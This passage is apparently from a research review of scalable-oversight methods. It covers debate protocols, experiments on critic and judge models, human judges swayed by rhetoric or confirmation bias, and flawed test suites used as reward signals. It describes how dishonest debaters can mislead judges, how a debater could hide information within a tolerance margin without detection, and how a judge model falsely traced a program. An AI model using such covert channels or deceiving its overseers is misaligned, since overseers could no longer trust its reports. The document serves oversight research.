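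The protocol requires the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about its claims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion. If a conclusion requires the support of a majority of studies and two thirds support it, ρ is only 4, however many studies there are. If 50 of 99 studies support it, ρ is 50, because a flaw in any one of those 50 would overturn it.

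If the prover has no stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe choice because the protocol can't tell whether a conclusion that rests on an unstable argument is true. In effect, they accept more false alarms to avoid missed errors. Completeness also requires provability, their term for the prover's ability to answer every smaller question that might come up.

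The guarantee covers only the average over many questions, so the protocol could fail on any particular one. A suitable estimator exists for each dishonest prover, but it may have to adapt to that prover's strategy. An honest prover is guaranteed an expected payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1/4,096. To keep a dishonest prover's unearned gain, η, below this amount, the estimator may need a lot of computation, because the bound on its size contains the factor 1/η², which is then more than 16 million. An early preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

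*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed some of these weaknesses. In its protocol, the opponent either shows that the argument is too fragile, in which case its author loses, or picks one claim to pursue. Suppose the author says that two thirds of the studies support a conclusion when fewer than half do. At least a sixth of all the studies must then be misreported, so a study the opponent picks at random from the supposed two thirds has at least a one in four chance of being misreported. On each individual question, honesty is the best strategy for both sides, whatever the other does.

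If the debate goes three levels deep, the chance of catching the lie is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, so about 190 repeated debates would catch it 95% of the time. With 99 claims at each level, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats the judge as a black box that answers questions. Verifying a true claim that has only fragile arguments therefore takes a lot of work in any debate of this kind.

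All of these proofs assume that the judge is right about the final claim. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true final claims, independently in each debate, an honest debater would have an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 190 debates. A developer who treated one loss as proof of a lie would then flag most correct answers.

Debaters also have some freedom in what they report even when the judge's verdicts are correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which a debater reports probabilities and the judge overturns only those that are off by more than a set margin. A debater can adjust its reports within that margin to convey information unrelated to the question, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Detection and false-alarm rates wouldn't reveal this, because the debater could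 do it while winning honestly.

### Earlier experiments with and without hidden evidence

The clearest early gains came from experiments in which the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about passages that only the debaters could read. They made the debaters more persuasive by, for example, generating several arguments and keeping the one preferred by a separate model, which hadn't seen the passage either. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

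In consultancy, the same technique made judges less accurate because it helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues point out that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones. The dishonest consultants therefore had more room to improve, which suggests that consultancy could look safer with today's models than it would with models that are better at defending incorrect answers.

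A judge who can't see the passage benefits from any relevant quotation, so these gains don't show that debate helps a judge who can see everything but lacks the skill to assess it. Elasky and colleagues note that debate has a smaller advantage when the judge can read the passage. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues included mathematics, coding and logic tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, and found small gains or none on them. Its main version also made consultancy an easy baseline to beat by assigning the consultant a wrong answer half the time.

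### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tested debate with no hidden evidence and a fairer baseline. In that baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer argued unopposed for its own answer rather than one the researchers had assigned. The critic in the debates was another instance of the proposer's model, and a weaker model was the judge. Debates had two rounds of speeches, which both sides wrote at the same time.

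Three pairs of models worked on up to about 1,000 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determined whether an answer was correct. Two pairs worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. A puzzle answer counted as correct only if every cell matched. Between 26% and 40% of the answers were wrong, depending on the pair.

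Each cell in the table gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate, then J in brackets. The rates are converted from the researchers' figures, which were shares of all answers. "One critique" means the judge saw the answer and the critic's opening statement but no further speeches.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
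| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, programs | 35%, 6% (0.29) | 39%, 5% (0.34) | 70%, 5% (0.65) | 67%, 5% (0.62) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 64%, 17% (0.47) | 51%, 1% (0.50) | 76%, 0% (0.76) | 78%, 0% (0.78) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, puzzles | 60%, 35% (0.25) | 30%, 4% (0.26) | 51%, 1% (0.50) | 53%, 1% (0.52) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, programs | 60%, 5% (0.54) | 58%, 7% (0.51) | 54%, 5% (0.49) | 58%, 5% (0.53) |
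| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, programs | 68%, 21% (0.46) | 62%, 16% (0.46) | 68%, 17% (0.51) | 57%, 12% (0.46) |

The Gemini figures for the answer alone and for consultancy are approximate, because those two runs didn't always judge equally correct answers.

Debate beat consultancy in three pairs. Missed errors fell from 16.0% of all answers under consultancy to 8.7% under debate for the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. Most answers were correct, so the drops are larger as a share of the wrong answers, at 23 to 28 points. False alarms fell by less than two points of all answers in each pair. Macro-F1, the measure Elasky and colleagues chose, rose by 14.0 points for the larger Qwen pair and Gemini, and by 15.7 for Opus.

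The other two pairs showed no clear gain. Macro-F1 changed by +1.4 points for the gpt-oss pair and −0.2 for the smaller Qwen pair, and the samples were large enough that a true gain of more than about 3 to 5 points is unlikely. In the smaller Qwen pair, debate lowered both detection and false alarms compared with consultancy, so J stayed the same.

A judge that improved with debate was not necessarily good. After a full debate, the Opus pair had a J of 0.52, slightly below the 0.54 that the gpt-oss judge reached by reading the answer alone. The puzzle results are imprecise because only about 45 answers in each puzzle pair were wrong. The 95% interval for the detection rate after a debate is 64% to 87% for Gemini and 39% to 67% for Opus.

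The benefit of debate also depends on what it is compared with. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it caught 60% of wrong answers, and 53% after a debate. But with only the answer, it also rejected 35% of correct answers, often because it had worked out a slightly wrong rule for the puzzle. When the proposer explained its answer, the judge rejected far fewer correct answers but accepted far more wrong ones. Adding the critic restored most of the lost detection without bringing back the false rejections.

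In one of the Opus puzzles, for example, the proposer's grid had 165 wrong cells, and the proposer explained it as four quadrants made from copies and mirror images of the input. In consultancy, the judge checked the rows the proposer had cited, then accepted the answer. The judge never tested the explanation against a worked example that contradicted it. In the debate, the critic objected that the input appeared twice in the grid, then dropped the point. The judge returned to it, found that each worked example contained the input only once, and rejected the answer.

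### A critic worth listening to

Elasky and colleagues tried to explain why some pairs gained and others didn't. It wasn't enough for the critic to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairs. What distinguished the pairs was whether the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could from the answer alone. The researchers measured this with macro-F1, and J shows the same split:

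| Pair | J of the critic's stance | J of the judge, answer alone | Change in J from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen | 0.68 | 0.29 | +0.28 |
| Gemini | 0.76 | 0.47 | +0.28 |
| Opus | 0.46 | 0.25 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss | 0.42 | 0.54 | +0.02 |
| Smaller Qwen | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was considerably worse than the judge. Its macro-F1 was about six points lower by Elasky and colleagues' own counts, although they call the gap slight. The critic caught only 47% of the wrong programs, while the judge, the smaller model, caught 60% on its own, so the judge had little reason to follow the critic.

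In the three pairs that gained, the judge's score after hearing the critic was within three points of the critic's own. A developer could therefore have used the critic's stance as the verdict, without a judge, and had about the same error rates. Developers might still want a judge because the critic is an instance of the stronger model, which they may not trust. But this experiment didn't test how well a judge resists an untrustworthy critic, because critics were told they would lose if they disagreed with an answer the judge found correct. The proposers also weren't told to hide errors.

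Critics endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of all cases. In 85% to 100% of these endorsements that the researchers reviewed, the critic had checked the answer against the proposer's own assumptions. The proposer and critic were instances of the same model, so they probably shared many blind spots. Critics objected to a correct answer in 1% to 2% of puzzle cases and 3% to 11% of programming cases. In one case, a critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that lowered a counter, and concluded that the program gave the wrong result. When the proposer pointed to the missing line, the critic repeated the trace. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of a program is easier to make plausible than a false rule for a puzzle, because the rule has to fit several worked examples.

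### Whether the judge checks the objection

A good objection is also useless if the judge doesn't check it. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the program or working out the rule. The table shows the share of verdicts in which it had.

| Pair | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
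|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Smaller Qwen | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The gpt-oss and smaller Qwen judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. They tended to summarize the two sides' arguments and treat the critic's opinion as testimony. In one case, a program printed 4 for an input of 0 when the correct answer was 1, and the critic named this exact input. The judge replied with a table in which it falsely claimed that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. It then accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

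Each programming figure is based on 51 to 89 verdicts, which gives a margin of error of 10 to 13 points, far too small to explain the drop from 82% to 31%. But no human has checked these reviews, and a reviewer that was consistently too strict or too lenient could have skewed all the figures in the same direction.

The experiment can't separate the effects of a better critic and a judge that checks, because the three pairs that gained had both and the other two had neither. Those three were also the most capable pairs. With only five pairs, some other difference in capability could explain the results, and Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. It still suggests a simple test for developers to run before using debate on a new kind of task. They could label a small sample of answers, compare the critic with the judge alone, and read some verdicts to see whether the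 judge checks objections.

### One critique is enough

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pair, one critique cost about 2 cents per program and a full debate about 6 cents, excluding the cost of writing the program. In the smaller Qwen pair, the later speeches made the judge more lenient but not more accurate overall, changing 104 verdicts from reject to accept and only 28 from accept to reject.

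Extra argument from the proposer's side didn't produce the same benefit. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own program. This made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one. They tested only how well judges label finished answers, so later speeches might still help when developers train models through debate.

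### How much depends on the prompt and the judge

Debate's 14-point gain over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair came partly from the judge's instructions, which told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, trace an example itself, reject a program only for a specific failing input, and accept it when in doubt. When the researchers removed these instructions, macro-F1 for consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while debate stayed at about 0.84. The gain fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers treat as the more reliable estimate.

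Asking for a failing input seems to have encouraged the judge to invent one. In one debate, the proposer and critic agreed that a program was correct, and it passed all ten hidden tests. The judge rejected it, claiming that it overwrote the last item in a list, although the previous line prevented this. Removing the instructions didn't help every judge. Without them, gpt-oss-20B's macro-F1 fell by 2.4 to 6.9 points depending on the procedure, partly because it more often gave verdicts in an unreadable format.

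A stronger judge also reduced the benefit. The researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, and reused the transcripts. Macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.80 when the judge read the answer alone, but stayed at 0.85 with one critique. The gain of full debate over consultancy fell to 3.3 points, or 1.9 with the simpler instructions, a difference that could be due to chance. If a developer has a trustworthy judge as capable as the model that wrote the answer, debate may add little.

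### Tasks that hide whether debate works

Faulty ground truth can make a debate look worse than it is. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a collection of Python programming tasks, the same researchers reported a false-positive rate (by their usual definition, the share of wrong programs that the judge accepted) of 90% with debate and 30% when the judge saw only the answer. They attribute the result to ambiguous tasks and faulty tests. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day, so January 1 to January 10 should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge's acceptance of them was counted as an error. The explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing if the researchers had repeated the experiment on their corrected version of the tasks.

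Mathematics problems graded only by the final answer caused a different difficulty. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes pilot debates in which models reached correct answers through illogical steps, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which the models were unlikely to have memorized. A critic who exposes a bad step in such a solution is right, but a judge who rejects the answer because of it raises a false alarm. The researchers plan to use problems with a marking scheme for each step instead.

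It isn't known whether the gains on programs and puzzles extend to work such as a research proposal, where the flaw may be a doubtful assumption. A critic can point to an input on which a program fails, and the judge can trace the program on that input, but an objection to an assumption may leave the judge with two plausible arguments and nothing simple to check.

### When a few fact-checks make the judge worse

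Allowing judges to check a few facts made them worse in an experiment where two instances of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented worlds. Both debaters had a page-long description of the relevant world. One defended the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The judge, either another Llama 3.3 70B or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, couldn't see the description, but it could ask another model that had it whether the text supported particular statements. That model answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". Each question was debated three times, for a total of 318 debates.

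| Questions allowed | Wrong answer won, 70B judge | Wrong answer won, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Both judges failed 7.5 percentage points more often with two questions than with none. A judge that must choose between a right and a wrong answer misses errors and raises false alarms equally often if either answer could be the one under review, so J is one minus twice the failure rate. J fell from 0.96 to 0.81 for the larger judge and from 0.63 to 0.48 for the smaller one. The increase in failures is clear for the larger judge, from about 6 to 30, but less certain for the smaller one, especially since the three debates on each question weren't independent.

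Some failures occurred because the fact-checker, when questioned by a judge, called the honest debater's true or nearly true statements false. One judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but not whether there had been a dispute, so the right reply was "not addressed". The checker replied "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable. Such mistakes caused about 60% of the larger judge's new failures.

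In other failures, the judge asked the fact-checker about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and concluded that this debater had the better case. This pattern accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new failures. A better fact-checker wouldn't prevent them, because the replies were already correct.

The larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates when it could ask 20 questions. Thorough checking might solve the problem, but this result is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. These results come from older models and simple questions, and a more capable judge might choose its questions better. Still, they show that a judge with access to evidence can be less accurate than one without it, as also happened when Zhou and Lin gave a panel poorly chosen sources.

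### Debate as the gap widens

Debate is meant for cases in which the debaters are more capable than the judge, so its success rate should ideally not fall as that gap grows. In *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues measured the gap with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means the stronger side should win about ten games for every one it loses. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate of the study's four oversight games at a fixed gap, but that its success rate still fell as the overseen system became stronger.

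This is compatible with the finding that debate adds more when the judge is weaker than the critic. A wider gap leaves more room for the critic to improve on the judge's own verdict, but it can also make the judge less able to check the critic's claims. The size of the gap also depends on which ability one measures. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the largest difference among the five pairs. Yet Flash had the highest J of any judge after a debate, because checking an objection against a few example grids is much easier than solving the puzzle. A judge equally far behind might do much worse on a task where objections are harder to check.

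## People as judges of AI arguments

*AI safety via debate* proposed using people as judges, and a developer who doesn't fully trust any AI judge still needs people to give at least some verdicts. In several experiments, opposing arguments and critiques have helped people catch more errors, but an argument's style or a model's good track record can mislead them.

### Debates over hidden texts

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as both debaters and judges, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read a science fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. In consultancy, the study's other procedure, one person argued for a single answer, which was wrong in half the cases. The researchers also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4 making the arguments.

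| Procedure | Judgments | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 84% | 16% | 0.68 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 60% | 12% | 0.48 |
| Debate between two GPT-4s | 87 | 78% | 78% | 22% | 0.56 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 87% | 26% | 0.61 |

The two rates for debate follow from its accuracy because there are only two answers to choose between. The 12% figure assumes that exactly half the human consultants argued for the wrong answer.

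Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much less effective at misleading judges, who were right more often when it argued for a wrong answer (87%) than for a right one (74%), perhaps because its arguments for wrong answers were noticeably weak. Consultancy with GPT-4 therefore looked as good as debate, the same distortion that Khan and colleagues pointed out.

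The advantage of debate over consultancy between people is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the consultancies began months after the debates, with a different mix of participants. Many of the judges' mistakes in debates looked avoidable. In 46% of these mistakes the honest debater had left out useful evidence, in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. In consultancy, 52% of mistakes happened because the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which would probably be harder with a more skilled one.

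### Critiques written by models

A person may need only a list of possible faults to check, rather than a full debate. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked paid reviewers to list every flaw they could find in summaries of long texts. Some reviewers also saw eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them. In one set of summaries, the writer had planted a flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 4 to 32 points.

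The writers of these summaries also judged whether each objection was valid. They accepted 71% of objections from reviewers with help and 73% from reviewers without it, which suggests that the critiques didn't make reviewers careless. But reviewers with help raised more objections. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, so invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. A developer who rejected a summary after any objection might therefore catch more errors but also get more false alarms.

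The experiment doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because that would require summaries known to have no flaws. Reviewers found fault with 54% of the model-written summaries when they had no help and 78% when they had it. It isn't clear how much of the increase came from real flaws.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to criticize code. These critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The critics also found hundreds of errors that earlier reviewers had missed in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", though this count isn't a detection rate.

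### Rhetoric in detective debates

The critics in these experiments were trying to help, but a model trained to win debates might instead learn whatever style of argument persuades people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Brown University using four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, both using facts from the same story.

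The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches with one of four techniques: building the argument around facts stated at the start (anchoring), using a logical fallacy, adding jargon, or adding length. They altered the true side in half of these debates and the false side in the other half. The 64 altered debates and one unaltered debate per story made 68 in total. Each of 369 participants judged one debate without seeing the story.

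On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the altered side, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, since only about 75 people judged each technique.

The average combines uneven results. Participants chose the first speaker's suspect in 71% of unaltered debates, 67% of debates where the first speaker's speeches were altered, and 50% of debates where the second speaker's were. The techniques seem to have helped the second speaker a lot and the first speaker not at all. But because only 72 people judged unaltered debates, a gain of up to about 9 points for the first speaker is also plausible.

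The participants were also hardly better than chance to begin with, identifying the culprit in about 51% of unaltered debates (a J of about 0.03). The six AI models used as test judges did little better, with 13 correct verdicts out of 24. One reason may be that the researchers picked the innocent suspect whom readers of each story most often thought guilty. The study therefore shows that rhetoric can move people who have little idea which side is right. If it moved the judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates as far toward the false side, their accuracy would fall from 84% to about 75% and J from 0.68 to 0.51. The effect would probably be smaller when the evidence is clearer.

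Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if at least one of the six AI judges moved toward the altered side and none moved away. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate how well these techniques work in general. But a model rewarded for winning would also keep the arguments that worked and drop the rest, so the selection is a reasonable way to simulate the danger such a model poses.

After giving their verdicts, participants rated how noticeable any biased style of argument was. If every answer above "not at all" counts as a flag, 164 of 297 people flagged altered debates (55.2%, ranging from 49.3% to 61.1% by technique) and 35 of 72 flagged unaltered ones (48.6%). J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, is about 0.07, with an interval from roughly −0.06 to 0.19, so the flags may not distinguish altered debates from unaltered ones. Jargon was the hardest technique to notice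 (J = 0.01) and length the easiest (J = 0.12).

Only 88 of the 297 correctly named the altered side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognizing a technique might help people resist it, or people who already disbelieved a side might have been more willing to call it biased. The 88 were still no better at identifying the culprit, because the altered side was telling the truth about half the time.

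Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but the true side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier.

### Trusting a model that is usually right

The judges in the hidden-text debates began with almost no opinion. In 91% of debates they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. A person reviewing an AI system's work will often know what the system answered and that its answers are usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied what this knowledge does to people's judgment. (The same group assembled *FindTheFlaws*.)

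Recchia and colleagues first re-examined the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with an unreliable model answered more questions correctly than either the people or the model alone. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise copied the model.

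This strategy can raise accuracy without much oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of questions, and the model is right on 70% of questions whether or not the person knows them. Together they get 30% + 0.7 × 70%, or 79%, which is better than either alone. But the person catches only 30% of the model's errors, all on questions the person could have answered without the model. On questions too hard for the person, the person catches none of the model's errors, even if the model is good enough to keep accuracy high.

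The message counts don't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions may lead to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on questions about long stories, where participants had too little time to read the text and so rarely knew the answer themselves.

Their own experiments found no benefit from two simple kinds of help. In the first, with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73%.

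In the second, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew that such answers were right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts thought only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer when GPT-4 was wrong.

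Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%, but participants may still have provided some oversight. A quarter of the answers were wrong, so someone who rejected 10% of the right answers and caught 26% of the wrong ones would also score 74%, with a J of 0.16. Participants became less confident in GPT-4's wrong answers than in its right ones, so their judgments carried some information, but they couldn't use it to score higher than accepting every answer would have.

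More worryingly, participants' confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose after they did their research. Several said they had concluded the model was right because they found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, so becoming more confident isn't always a mistake. Suppose the research turns up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding none should multiply the odds that the model is right by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, while finding one should cut them to a quarter. A careful researcher would become slightly more confident in most wrong answers and much less confident in a fifth of them, so the average log odds for wrong answers, which Recchia and colleagues measured, would fall. The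 participants' average rose, which supports the diagnosis of bias. But there were only 12 wrong answers, and some of the rise could have come from people who had trusted the model too little at first.

An opponent might reduce this overconfidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate made both groups more accurate. Among people with mainstream views who began and ended with a wrong judgment, confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and 9.9% after debate. However, unlike GPT-4, those consultants weren't right three times out of four. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which a procedure with human judges beat open consultancy with a leading model.

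### Accepting a claim only after passed checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a stricter rule for accepting a model's claim. A check counts in the claim's favour only if a false claim would have a known chance of failing it, however the model responds. The person accepts the claim once it has passed enough checks, and rejects it if it fails one or time runs out. So a search that finds no contradiction counts only if someone can show how often it would expose a false claim.

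For example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, then picks requirements at random and checks each against the original records. A persuasive explanation can't change which requirements the organizer picks or what the records contain. The organizer can still follow up on suspicious entries, as long as a fixed share of the checks remains random.

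Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person performs it correctly, and c the lowest probability that the person does so. Each check then catches a false claim with a probability of at least c(1 − q), so the chance that a false claim passes all n checks has an upper limit:

missed errors ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

A true claim, however, must survive every check. If a is the lowest probability that an honest model supplies the evidence a check needs, then

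false alarms ≤ 1 − (a·c)ⁿ

The limits on q, c and a must hold whatever happened in earlier rounds, but the checks don't have to be independent. Both formulas assume that any human slip produces the wrong verdict, so a false claim passes or a true one fails.

The table applies these formulas to a check that exposes a false claim half the time, assuming the model always supplies the evidence. Each cell gives the lowest possible detection rate, the highest possible false-alarm rate, and the resulting minimum J in brackets.

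| Checks | No slips | Slips in 2% of checks | Slips in 10% of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 0% (0.50) | 49%, 2% (0.47) | 45%, 10% (0.35) |
| 4 | 94%, 0% (0.94) | 93%, 8% (0.85) | 91%, 34% (0.56) |
| 10 | 99.9%, 0% (1.00) | 99.9%, 18% (0.82) | 99.7%, 65% (0.35) |

Repeating the check makes missed errors rare even when people slip fairly often, but it also causes more false alarms. When people slip in 10% of checks, the guaranteed J is highest after four checks, and after ten it is no better than after one.

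A developer could reduce false alarms by having a second person repeat any failed check before rejecting the claim. If the two people slip independently, a true claim fails a round only when both slip, which happens 1% of the time instead of 10%. The limit on false alarms after four rounds then falls from 34% to 4%. Detection also falls, from 91% to 87%, because both people must perform the check correctly to catch a false claim, but the guaranteed J rises from 0.56 to 0.84.

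Splitting a review into small checks doesn't always make its verdicts more informative. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* compares two ways to check a matrix multiplication with the same total effort. A person who redoes the whole calculation gets it right 93.8% of the time, so the limit is 6.2% for both missed errors and false alarms. Five quick random tests, each of which exposes a wrong result at least half the time, lower the limit on missed errors to 3.3%, which meets the example's 5% target, but raise the limit on false alarms to 8.9%. The guaranteed J is 0.88 either way. The example assumes the human error rates instead of measuring them.

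When a claim has many parts, random checks may be impractical. If a schedule fails one of 100 requirements, a random draw picks that requirement 1% of the time. A person who gets 10% of checks wrong would need more than 300 random checks to reduce the chance of missing the failure to 5%. In that many checks, they would almost certainly mark at least one requirement of a correct schedule as failed. Checking the whole list twice would take 200 checks and, if the mistakes were independent, would catch a single failure 99% of the time.

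Nobody has yet shown that people can perform such checks reliably enough. An average success rate wouldn't establish c, because a deceptive model might present accurate records in a confusing way to make mistakes more likely. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

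Letting a reviewer question an answer isn't enough without checks of known strength. In simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could challenge them, but didn't follow the proposed rule. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, it accepted 67% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones unchanged, so J (the difference between these rates) was 0.52. On the harder questions in Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones, so J was −0.07.

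The proposal works best for claims that people can break into a complete list of requirements and compare with reliable records. It would be much harder to apply to the detective stories, where both sides used the same facts but disagreed about what they meant.

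## Tests and answer checkers as reward oracles

The debate judge's 67% detection rate depends on the hidden tests that determined which programs counted as faulty. Whether developers use such tests to score a judge or to assign reward, flaws in the tests make the results less reliable.

### One test, two errors

Suppose a model has to write a function that takes a list of numbers and a target, and returns two numbers from the list that add up to the target. The test suite runs the function on the list 2, 7, 11 with a target of 9 and compares the result with the stored answer, [2, 7]. The model gets a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

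One program checks only neighbouring numbers. It returns [2, 7] and earns the reward because 2 and 7 are neighbours in the test list. It would find nothing in the list 2, 11, 7, so the test has missed an error. Another program checks every pair, but works backwards and returns [7, 2]. This answer is right because the task didn't specify an order, but it earns nothing because it doesn't match the expected answer, so the same test has also raised a false alarm.

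Adding the list 2, 11, 7 to the suite would catch the faulty program, but the suite would still reject the correct one. Fixing that false alarm requires changing the suite to accept either order. Extra tests can increase false alarms, because each one may enforce another detail that the task left open.

### Audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a set of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem report and the project's code, then writes a patch, which is a change to the code. The patch must pass tests that failed before the project's developers fixed the problem, and older tests that check whether anything else has broken. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

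OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, those that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the audited problems.

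In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow: they required details of the original fix that a correct patch doesn't need. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check what it does. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, one original patch fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

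The 59.4% is a share of problems, not of correct patches, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. It also comes from problems that were more likely than average to have faulty tests. It is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500 if none of the others had a serious fault. That is still more than Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark.

The audit provides little evidence about how often tests accept wrong patches, because such tests make problems easier to pass and OpenAI examined only problems that o3 often failed. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that searched for wrong patches that would pass the tests and found one for 28.5% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench Verified.

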